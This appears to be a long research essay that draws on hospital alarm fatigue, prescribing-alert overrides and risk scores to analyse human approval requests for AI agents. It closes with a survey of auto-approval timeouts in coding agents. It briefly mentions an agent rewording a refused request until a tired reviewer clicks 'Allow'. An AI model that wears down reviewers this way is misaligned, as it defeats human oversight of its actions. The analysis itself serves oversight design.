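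Self-reports also provide little evidence about the cause of alarm fatigue. Some studies in the review found more alarm fatigue among experienced staff, and others found less. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If exposure were the main cause, one would expect a difference, though a survey this small could easily miss a moderate one. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers generally accept that more alarms mean more alarm fatigue, but lack evidence on how closely the two are related.

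Claims about alarm fatigue can become stronger as reviews repeat them. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey in which 93% of nurses thought alarm fatigue may cause staff to silence or ignore alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) cites this review but states that 93% reported that alarm fatigue had led to alarms being silenced or ignored, which turns an opinion about a possible effect into a report of actual events. The 2020 review also describes one patient who died after staff did not respond to low-heart-rate alarms, but the 2026 paper cites it for "cases" with "fatal outcomes".

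The best-known figures on deaths have changed in a similar way. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, published an alert called *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals*. It lists 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. The reported causes include an absent or inadequate alarm system (30 reports), alarms that staff could not hear everywhere (25), alarms that someone had inappropriately turned off (36) and improper settings (21). These figures overlap because an event can have several causes. Lewandowska and colleagues, however, attribute all 98 events to an incorrect or delayed reaction to an alarm.

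In its alert, the Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gives no number for it. It also warns that reporting is mostly voluntary and that the data can't be used to determine how common such events are or whether they are increasing. We know from the deaths that alarm failures can be fatal, but not how many patients would have lived if nurses had heard fewer alarms.

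### Timing nurses on video

Bonafide and colleagues used up to six small cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital to film 36 nurses caring for 40 patients, for 210 hours in total. When a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door. They compared this time with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives response times in minutes.

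| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, model estimate | Intensive care, observed median | Ward, model estimate | Ward, observed median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 8.3 |

In the statistical model, responses slowed as nonactionable alarms increased. Observed median response times followed the same pattern in intensive care but not on the ward, where the median was shortest after 80 or more nonactionable alarms. The slowdown on the ward came from the longest waits. After 80 or more nonactionable alarms, a quarter of the potentially critical alarms went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes after fewer than 30. The figures for 80 or more nonactionable alarms come from only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

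Bonafide and colleagues describe the result as consistent with alarm fatigue, but the study was too small to adjust for nurses' workload or how ill the patients were. An unstable patient might trigger more alarms and also keep the nurse busy with other tasks. Slow responses could also cause some of the alarms, since a sensor that has slipped off will keep triggering them until somebody puts it back.

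The same team's larger 2017 study accounted for several such factors. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the 100 patients' monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time.

The 2017 result weakens the case that a burst of useless alarms slows nurses down soon afterwards, but it doesn't rule out a slower process. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes and the others in 8.8, which could mean that nurses learn over months to distrust alarms or, equally, that they learn which alarms can wait. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that responses also became slightly slower with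 each hour of a shift. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* connects this slowdown with chronic alarm fatigue, but ordinary tiredness or a backlog of work would have the same effect.

### Slow responses as a failure or a sensible choice

At the rate that Drew and colleagues recorded, a nurse with two patients would hear about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about one every four minutes. If each check took two minutes, checking them all would take more than six hours. Nurses therefore can't respond to every alarm immediately, and it matters which responses they delay.

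The 2017 study gives some evidence that nurses respond faster to the alarms that matter. Healio reports an response time of 1.2 minutes for alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Nurses took 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, and 10.7 minutes if not. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and concludes that they were very good at predicting which alarms mattered.

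Nurses who chose at random could not have achieved this. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites a claim that nurses answer about 10% of alarms if they believe 10% are true, much like the students in the experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton. But the nurses in Philadelphia seem to have considered the type of alarm and the patient's history when choosing which alarms to answer. In signal detection terms, they had some sensitivity of their own, not just a reluctance to respond.

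The figure of under a minute is somewhat uncertain because there were only 50 actionable alarms. The definition may also be circular. If a child's oxygen level drops but would recover without help after five minutes, a nurse who arrives within 30 seconds may give oxygen, which makes the alarm actionable. If the nurse arrives after ten minutes, there is nothing left to treat, and the same alarm may count as nonactionable. The 2015 definition also covers alarms that should have led to treatment, which reduces this problem but requires reviewers to judge what should have happened.

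*Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, a test of a smartwatch that helps nurses sort alarms, reports contrary evidence. Nurses without the watch had a median response time of 8.12 minutes for actionable alarms and 3.62 minutes for the rest. If they had judged well which alarms mattered, they should have responded faster to the actionable ones.

The effect of visitors is similarly hard to interpret. In the 2017 study, nurses responded in 6.3 minutes when no family was in the room and in 11.7 minutes when family was present. The slower response is reasonable if parents will call for help when a child looks ill, but a parent may not notice a dangerous heart rhythm. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, a study of a neonatal unit, many nurses said they responded faster when parents were there. The units may have differed,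 or nurses may be mistaken about how they respond when parents are present.

In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 intensive care nurses at three hospitals in China about alarm fatigue. New nurses often failed to notice alarms or stopped whatever they were doing to answer them. With experience, nurses learned to judge an alarm's priority from its colour and tone, and finished what they were doing if the alarm could wait. Some prevented alarms by replacing an infusion just before it ran out.

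The same nurses also described habits that are harder to defend. One said of a familiar, repeated alarm, "I would just press the button to silence it." Another had seen colleagues switch off blood pressure monitoring. One nurse had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped, and nobody noticed in time because the alarm had been silenced. The team resuscitated the patient, who did not recover fully. The nurse who spoke of pressing the button also described a patient whose alarms were mostly false, but one signalled a real fall in blood pressure, which she caught because she had not muted the monitor.

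A nurse who postpones checking a low-priority alarm saves effort and can still respond if it continues or a more serious one sounds. Silencing the alarm also saves effort, but it removes the next warning, so the nurse has to notice any change in the patient some other way.

Nurses also ration attention among tasks unrelated to monitors. In *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care*, a survey of neonatal and children's intensive care nurses, more than 85% said that basic tasks such as infection control and checking vital signs were always done. Only 45% to 53% said the same of time-sensitive tasks, such as answering a patient's call light within five minutes. The nurses mainly blamed staffing and communication for missed care, so reducing alarms alone might not fix it. Some omissions also look worse than they are. For example, two-thirds said that helping children to walk was never done, but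 the survey included nurses who care for newborns.

Anyone who leaves some alarms waiting will occasionally leave the wrong one, so a death after a missed alarm does not prove that the nurse's general approach was unreasonable. The Joint Commission describes a man with a head injury whose monitor signalled a rising heart rate and falling oxygen for about an hour. Staff responded only when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing, and he later died. Waiting an hour is not sensible if the alarms continue and the patient is getting worse. Slower responses late in a shift are also hard to justify as good judgement, unless alarms become less reliable as the day goes on. For most alarms, though, a delay of several minutes seems reasonable when the monitor is usually wrong or irrelevant.

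### Programmes that reduce alarms

Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which programmes cut the total by 18.5% to 89%, and waiting briefly before notifying staff cut false alarms by 25% to 67%. Delays work because many alarm conditions end on their own. In one of the San Francisco units, Drew and colleagues counted 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart signal that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. Only 9% lasted more than a minute, so a one-minute delay would have prevented about nine in ten, but staff would have learned of every change that lasted longer a minute later.

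It is less clear that fewer alarms lead to better responses. Lewandowska and colleagues describe an American hospital that reduced alarms by 30%, after which 12% fewer staff thought disturbing alarms occurred too often. This modest improvement in staff opinion doesn't show that nurses reached patients sooner.

A few programmes did measure responses to alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting it, and dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Behaviour changed, but in more than half of cases nurses still silenced or ignored the alarm, delayed their response, or turned the alarm off without investigating. Every delay counted as a failure, even if the nurse had good reason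 to finish something else first.

Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center reports that nurses responded 15% to 59% faster after it reduced the number of alarms and gave emergencies such as cardiac arrest their own sounds. Because the hospital made both changes, the result does not show how much each contributed. A distinctive sound could speed up responses to cardiac arrests even if the number of other alarms stayed the same.

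With the smartwatch, the median response time fell from 8.12 to 3.27 minutes for actionable alarms and from 3.62 to 1.58 minutes for the others. Both fell by more than half, so the watch seems to have helped nurses check both kinds of alarm faster without making them much better at choosing which to check first. The nurses spent about as much time with patients as they did without the watch.

None of these results shows that fewer patients died or came to harm. Michels and colleagues conclude that there is still a significant gap in research on how well proposed remedies for alarm fatigue work. Patient outcomes are difficult to study because emergencies are rare. The five San Francisco units had 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests in a month, and a better alarm system could help only when staff would otherwise have responded too late. A study would need many hospitals or several years to detect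 such a benefit.

### From alarms to approval requests

A tired nurse may respond to an alarm late or not at all, while an equally tired reviewer may approve an agent's request immediately and start a harmful action. If the nurse ignores the alarm, the monitor does nothing to the patient, whose condition runs its course. The effect of ignoring an approval request depends on the system's default for unanswered requests. Many systems wait, which leaves the agent's task unfinished and gives the reviewer a reason to answer. Clicking "Allow" is the quickest way to clear the request and finish the task.

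A nurse who reaches a patient in 30 seconds has probably done well, but a reviewer who approves a long script in two seconds has probably not read it. A designer who borrowed response time as a measure from hospitals and rewarded fast responses could therefore encourage careless approvals. The rates at which reviewers approve harmful and legitimate requests would be much better measures.

Hospitals also offer more chances to correct a mistake. An ignored alarm may continue or be followed by a more serious one, and the nurses Zhu and colleagues interviewed said that coworkers come to check when a high-priority alarm goes unanswered. An AI system's approval request may appear on only one person's screen. Once that person approves it, a payment may go out or a file may reach the wrong recipient without further warning.

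The distinction between valid and actionable alarms applies well to warnings from AI agents. A warning that a command will delete files can be correct yet give the reviewer no reason to refuse, because the user may have asked for the deletion. A designer who counts only whether warnings are correct will overestimate how useful they are. Designers should also find out where the requests come from before blaming reviewers for inattention. One patient produced 45% of the rhythm alarms that Drew and colleagues checked, and one badly set rule could likewise produce a large share of an agent's requests.

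Reducing approval requests carries a different risk from reducing alarms. A short delay can remove an alarm because the patient may recover in the meantime, but waiting doesn't make a harmful request safe. If a designer removes the request and lets the action run, nobody has a chance to stop it.

Researchers could adapt the Philadelphia video studies by testing whether reviewers approve a larger share of harmful requests when they have seen more safe ones in the previous two hours. They would need to account for workload and time on shift, because the apparent effect of earlier alarms disappeared in the larger study, which considered such factors. Among hospital alerts, prescribing alerts are closer to AI approval requests than monitor alarms are, because a doctor who overrides one lets the order go ahead.

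## Hospital and agency records of responses to alerts and risk scores

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the hospital's software may interrupt with a warning that the dose is too high, the patient is allergic or the drug interacts badly with another. The doctor can change the order, cancel it or override the alert. The roles differ from those in an AI approval request, because the doctor proposes the action and the software warns against it. The software logs each response, so researchers can study decisions about real patients, and far more of them than a laboratory study could collect.

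### How often doctors override prescribing alerts

A 2006 review of 17 papers found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts (reprinted in van der Sijs, 2009, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*). *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found a similar range, 46% to 96%. More recently, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* analysed one hospital's logs and found that doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

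The averages hide large differences between kinds of alert. One hospital in the 2006 review graded its alerts as high or low level.

| Subject of the alert | High-level alerts overridden | Low-level alerts overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 85% | 93% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's condition | 73% | 85% |
| Overdose | 27% | 53% |

Doctors overrode high-level alerts less often in every row, but the subject of the alert mattered more than its level. They were much more likely to follow a mild warning about a dose than a serious one about a drug interaction, probably because a doctor can fix a dose by changing a number, while an interaction may require finding another drug. Reviewers of AI agents may likewise follow more warnings if the screen lets them make an easy correction, such as changing the recipient, as well as refuse the action.

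Effort probably also explains a result from outpatient clinics. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (Isaac, Weissman and colleagues, 2009) found that the odds of accepting an interaction alert were 0.03 times as high if the patient had already taken the drug. If doctors accepted 20% of alerts about drugs new to the patient, for example, they would accept less than 1% of alerts about drugs the patient had taken before. Some of this is good judgement, since a year of taking two drugs together without trouble is some evidence that the combination is safe. But some interactions do harm slowly, and that history might reassure a doctor who ought to check again.

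### When an override is the right decision

Whether a high override rate is good or bad depends on whether the alerts are useful. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were either irrelevant to the patient or already dealt with by doctors. Of the alerts that advised changing a dose, only about one in 50 justified action.

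To judge whether overrides were justified, researchers usually have pharmacists or doctors check a sample against the patient's chart, published guidelines and the prescriber's stated reason. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) used this method in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* and judged 68.2% of 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Reviewers generally judged overrides of allergy alerts appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction.

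For interaction alerts, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 0% to 95%. Doctors' judgement surely doesn't vary that much between hospitals. Poly and colleagues list another outpatient study that covers the same three years as Slight and colleagues' study and shares an author with it. Its raters judged only 12% of interaction alert overrides appropriate. The two studies may have had different samples, and they may also have used different rules for what counts as a good reason to override. Raters within each study agreed closely, which shows that they applied their rules consistently, but the rules could still be wrong.

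"Will monitor" is among the most common reasons doctors give for overriding alerts, and it is hard to assess. In a simulation, van der Sijs had 18 junior doctors enter 36 drug orders in a noisy room under time pressure, then asked them to explain how they had handled the alerts. For 30% of the alerts, the doctor's action or the reason for it was wrong. Some doctors who planned to monitor the patient named the wrong substance to measure. A researcher who accepted the written reason would have counted those overrides as careful decisions.

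The log can also record a doctor as overriding an alert when the doctor followed its advice. Some drugs, such as certain antibiotics and iron tablets, are safe together if the patient takes them a few hours apart. The software at van der Sijs's hospital in Rotterdam warned about such pairs but had no button for changing the times. A doctor who wanted to follow the advice without starting the order again had to override the alert and then correct the times. Most doctors did not correct them, however, and on 28 wards 83% of these prescriptions had the wrong interval. Nurses then corrected many of them, and patients received the drugs at the wrong interval in 47% of cases. An AI agent's payments and file deletions seldom get a later check like this.

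Even if every override were judged correctly, the share found appropriate would not measure how well a doctor uses alerts. Suppose a doctor receives 1,100 alerts, of which 100 deserve action, and overrides 1,000. A doctor who can tell them apart heeds the 100 that deserve action. A doctor who heeds 100 at random catches only about nine of those and overrides the other 91, yet about 909 of this doctor's 1,000 overrides (91%) are still appropriate because most of the alerts did not deserve action. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to judge the accepted alerts too and report the share of important alerts that doctors heeded, a measure similar to the harmful approval rate for AI requests.

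Poly and colleagues list five studies of injuries from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides of alerts to more injuries.

### Reminders that keep coming back

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) provide part of the evidence for alert fatigue in prescribing in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They tested two explanations that people often treat as one. The first is overload, in which a clinician has too much to sort through in the time available, and the second is desensitisation, in which a clinician becomes used to a familiar alert.

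The data covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, mostly about recommended care such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with the acceptance rate 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. It did not vary with the number of patients a clinician saw, so volume of work doesn't seem to be the cause.

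These comparisons are between clinicians, and ignoring reminders may partly cause the repeats. A flu vaccine reminder should stop once the patient has had the vaccine, but it may return at the next visit if the clinician ignored it. Clinicians who ignore reminders would then receive more repeats even if repetition had no effect on their responses. Ancker and colleagues also found that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of the other reminders, which fits poorly with the idea that overload leads clinicians to ignore them.

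Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by tracking six new reminders from the day they appeared. Acceptance did not start high and then fall, the pattern expected if familiarity weakens responses. They cite an earlier study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Recruiting for a trial is a favour to researchers, and clinicians' willingness to do it may fade sooner than their interest in vaccinating patients.

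The finding on repeats is the more useful one for AI agents. An agent that responds to a refusal by requesting the same action in slightly different words produces the kind of repeat that clinicians accepted least. Little harm follows if reviewers refuse these repeated requests. But a clinician who dismisses a prescribing alert lets the order through, and a reviewer who has come to dismiss an agent's warnings may likewise let an action through by clicking "Allow".

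### Severity rankings and blocked orders

When too many alerts look alike, one remedy is to make the dangerous ones stand out. The study designers most often cite for this is *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009). It compared two teaching hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One hospital displayed alerts in tiers by severity, and the other did not. The logs contained 71,350 alerts from one year.

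| | Ranked by severity | Not ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Doctors complied, all alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Doctors complied, most severe alerts | 100% | 34% |
| Doctors complied, moderately severe alerts | 29% | 10% |

At the hospital with ranked alerts, the most severe ones were "hard stops", which means that the software would not accept the order. Doctors complied because they had no alternative, and they would have done so even if the alert had been grey and badly worded, so the 100% does not measure persuasion. The figures also do not show how many of the blocked orders a careful doctor would have had good reason to place. Applied to approval requests, a hard stop prevents every harmful approval in the cases it covers, but it also refuses any sound request that it catches.

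The bottom row is more informative because doctors at both hospitals could override moderately severe alerts. Compliance was nearly three times as high where alerts were ranked. But the ranking changed more than the alerts' labels. Fewer alerts interrupted doctors at the hospital that used it, and a lecture slide on the study, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, attributes the difference in compliance to this. The two hospitals also had different staff and different order-entry software, and they were not randomly assigned to use ranked or unranked alerts. Any of these could account for some of the gap.

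Doctors at the hospital without rankings complied with 34% of the most severe alerts and 10% of the moderate ones. They could evidently distinguish many of the dangerous combinations from the others without a severity ranking, presumably because they know about drugs. A reviewer who can't read the code in an agent's request has no such knowledge, so a severity label could help that reviewer more if it is accurate and mislead them more if it isn't.

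Until 2015, the outpatient software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, interrupted doctors about moderate ones and displayed mild ones without interrupting. The hospital then moved to a commercial system that interrupted doctors for all three levels and distinguished them only by colour, icon and label. Acceptance of the most severe alerts dropped from 100% to 8.4%, and acceptance of moderate ones from 29.3% to 7.5%.

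The end of blocking explains part of the first drop but not the second. Nor is the second fully explained by the new system warning about more trivial combinations, because acceptance also fell for the same pair of drugs. Doctors accepted 29.6% of alerts about the antidepressant citalopram and the stomach drug omeprazole under the old system and 8.9% under the new commercial one. But the new system also interrupted doctors more than five times as often, showed alerts only when they were ready to sign and had finished the work of ordering, and let them dismiss a whole batch with one click.

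The hospital later tested one of these explanations by switching off the mildest alerts, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most severe ones rose from 9.1% to 12.7%. The number of alerts was therefore only a small part of the problem, unless doctors who had lost faith in the system needed longer to regain it. The timing, the single click and the missing block probably explain more. Doctors overrode about nine in ten of the most severe alerts despite their colour, icon and label, the features an AI approval request could most easily copy.

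Van der Sijs came closest to testing a label by itself. The hospital in Rotterdam added a description of how serious the drug interaction was to the top of each alert and changed nothing else in the system. Overrides rose from 10.8 to 12.8 per 100 orders. They rose by 25% for moderately serious interactions, 12% for the mildest and 6% for the most serious. Yet 62% of the 42 doctors who answered a survey said the new information was useful.

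The increase in overrides may not mean that the label backfired, because the study measured overrides per order, not per alert. If doctors prescribed more interacting drugs in the second period, overrides would have risen even if they treated each alert as before. Van der Sijs adds that doctors may have overridden more alerts and monitored the patients more closely, which would be a sensible response to learning that an interaction is only moderately serious. Still, the result does not support the idea that a severity label makes people heed serious warnings more.

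In a study of outpatient records by Isaac and colleagues, clinicians were also only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*.

A 2026 study, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, reports a much steeper gradient at a specialist hospital. The system stopped 96.9% of the faulty prescriptions at its "mandatory" level, 54.2% at the "warning" level and 1.0% (517 of 52,146) at the "reminder" level, so demoting a warning to a reminder comes close to deleting it. The levels also covered different kinds of error. Most errors of dose and quantity, which doctors can correct most easily, were at the warning level.

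### Warnings of sepsis

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and delays in treating it cause deaths. A sepsis warning is therefore truly urgent, unlike many warnings labeled urgent. Hospitals increasingly use software that calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient from the medical record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Epic, whose record system many American hospitals use, sells the model, and hundreds of those hospitals were using it at the time. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, which means it gave a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the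 scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, 0.63 corresponds to a d′ of only 0.47.

At the threshold Wong and colleagues examined, the model would have triggered alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). About 12% of these patients had sepsis, less than twice the rate among all patients. The model missed two-thirds of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Of the patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 (7%) whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time. Most of its correct alerts would therefore have been for patients whom doctors were already treating, making them valid but not actionable, like many bedside alarms.

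Epic had reported a higher area under the curve, between 0.76 and 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said the company wasn't wrong but had defined the onset of sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Other hospitals' data are closer to the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies covering more than 900,000 patients or stays and found an area under the curve of 0.65, with wide variation between hospitals.

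Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. By the same conversion, d′ is now between 1.3 and 2.0, a very large improvement. The study still reports many alerts and a low positive predictive value. This is because sepsis is uncommon. If 7% of patients have it and the threshold is low enough to catch 80% of them, about 16% of flagged patients have sepsis when d′ is 1.3 and about 33% when it is 2.0, so staff would still see at least two false warnings for each true one.

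The count also depends on whether one counts patients or alerts. The software updates a patient's score repeatedly, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that many studies reduce these scores to one result per patient, for example by using the highest. Staff, however, have to deal with each alert as it arrives. Approval requests from an AI agent can likewise be counted by task or by request, and a model that flags one task in ten may interrupt the reviewer many times during that task.

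None of these accuracy studies shows how doctors responded. The best-known study that does is by Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), who followed a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), in five hospitals. TREWS prompts a clinician to confirm or dismiss a possible case of sepsis, which is fairly close to an approval request. The hospitals monitored 590,736 patients, and the researchers focused on 6,877 who had sepsis and whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points (nearly a fifth) lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others.

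The studies of TREWS and the first Epic model measured different things, though the two systems are sometimes contrasted as a success and a failure. Wong and colleagues tested how well the Epic score identifies patients with sepsis. Adams and colleagues compared patients who all had sepsis and a TREWS alert, to see whether they did better when staff responded quickly. Their comparison therefore can't show how many patients would have died without TREWS. Patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly may also have had other advantages, such as a quieter ward or more obvious symptoms. Statistical adjustment removes such differences only as far as the medical record captures them.

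Trials that assign the alert at random are rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), a review of systems for emergency care, found that only three of 11 studies, including one of TREWS, had examined effects in practice as well as accuracy. In the only randomised trial of the three, at a hospital in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care.

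An urgent warning seems to have at least sped up treatment, but the figure covers only patients who had sepsis. False warnings could lead doctors to give antibiotics to people who don't need them. A hospital would have to count those cases too before it could say that its doctors were deciding better and not just treating more readily.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Hospital logs rarely show what a person would have done if the machine had displayed something else, but a software fault at an American child-welfare agency provided evidence of this kind. Call workers there decide whether a report of possible neglect or abuse should lead to an investigation. They see a score, calculated from several public databases, that estimates the risk of harm to the children. For a time, the system miscalculated some of the score's inputs, so some workers saw the wrong number.

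De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, so among families with the same displayed score, the chance of an investigation varied with the correct score. This held even for the highest scores, which workers could override only with a supervisor's approval. Workers' decisions had changed when the agency introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

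The workers' sensitivity to the tool's mistakes most likely came from information that the fault had not affected. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes in a summary of the study that the fault affected information about a family's earlier contact with child welfare, and that workers could find the correct history in the agency's own records. They also had the caller's account, which the score did not include.

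That limits how far the result applies to AI agents. A reviewer who sees only a file name and a risk score of 12 has no other information that could expose a wrong score. If the agent produces both the score and the description of the action, one mistake could corrupt both. The errors at the agency were also often mild, and the displayed score was usually still a reasonable guide. Workers may do better or worse when a score is wildly wrong, because the error is easier to notice but following the score does more damage. The fault also involved families' past records, so it did not affect cases at random, and the affected cases may have differed from the rest in ways that made workers look more closely.

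The study is still good evidence that people can keep thinking for themselves when they see an official score. Unlike most laboratory volunteers, these workers handled such calls for a living and had the authority to disagree with the score.

### Risk scores before trial

Judges making pretrial decisions often see a score for the risk that a defendant will fail to return to court or commit another crime. It is difficult to tell whether these scores improve decisions, because a mistaken release becomes visible when the defendant commits a crime, but no one learns whether a defendant given cash bail would have behaved well without it.

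*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) avoids this problem with a trial that randomised whether the judge saw the score and its recommendation. Suppose, for example, that judges handle 1,000 cases without the score and 1,000 with it.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail | 700 | 740 |
| Released, then offended or missed court | 140 | 150 |
| Released, no trouble | 560 | 590 |

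The records show that judges wrongly released 10 more people with the score than without it, and correctly released 30 more. Because the cases were divided at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would cause no trouble if released. If 30 more of them went free in one group, 30 fewer must have faced unnecessary bail. The researcher can therefore work out the change in both kinds of error without knowing which defendants faced unnecessary bail or how many there were in total. This requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision.

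In the real trial, the score did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. The researchers also estimated that decisions based on the score alone, or made by a large language model, would have been worse than the judges' decisions. A judge who gave such a score little weight was probably right. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, although it also finds large gaps in what is known about how individual judges respond.

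This contrasts with Green and Chen's experiment, in which scores changed how much weight members of the public gave to risk. Scores may influence judges less because judges have experience and habits, and they answer for their decisions. Opposite effects on different judges could also cancel out in the average.

The trial's design would suit approval requests very well, because when a reviewer refuses an agent's action, the action never runs and the company doesn't learn whether it would have done harm. A company could show an urgency signal on a random half of real requests and follow up only those that reviewers approved. It could then measure the difference in harmful approvals directly, and any fall in sound approvals would equal the rise in needless refusals. The company would need a great many decisions because harmful requests are so rare in ordinary use, but coding agents already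 generate very large numbers of approval requests.

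## Approval requests from AI agents in everyday use

Most AI agents wait for the user to answer an approval request, just as a prescribing alert usually stays on the screen until the doctor responds. Some agents carry on if the user hasn't answered in time, so a log of the actions taken then includes some that nobody approved.

### What happens when nobody answers

Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, searches the user's code and can propose a plan before it starts work. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, Devin waits thirty seconds for feedback by default and then proceeds with the plan. Users can change this setting or click "Wait for my approval", which Cognition advises for complex tasks. Thirty seconds is long enough to read about 120 words at an ordinary pace. Devin's plans often link to the relevant code, and a user who wants to check it will need longer.

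Google's coding agent Jules also begins with a plan. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that if the user navigates away, Jules approves the plan itself after a set time, which Google doesn't specify. This puts no pressure on someone who stays and reads, but a careful user who leaves the page to look something up might return to find Jules already writing code.

In January 2026 Google added a second agent to Jules that criticises and revises any plan that needs no human approval. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that task failures fell by 9.5%. That is a benefit, but a failure rate would not count cases where Jules completes a task but does something the user didn't want along the way.

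As of late 2025, the coding tool Gamecraft had an optional timer for questions that its agent asks partway through a task. Gamecraft's *Auto-Approve* describes a visible countdown on the first suggested answer, which the user can set from 1 to 300 seconds (the default is 60). When the countdown ends, the tool picks that answer unless the user has chosen another, edited one or typed a reply. Gamecraft rates this setting "low" risk and automatic file edits "high". But if a user has turned on both, a question about which of two files to overwrite may be the last chance to object before the agent overwrites one.

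Temporal, a company whose software keeps long-running programs going through crashes, publishes a sample agent with the opposite default. In *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a language model proposes an action, and the program pauses for human approval if the action looks risky. The example request is to delete all test data from a production database. If nobody answers within five minutes, the program cancels the action. It could wait for days without using computing power, so the time limit is a design choice.

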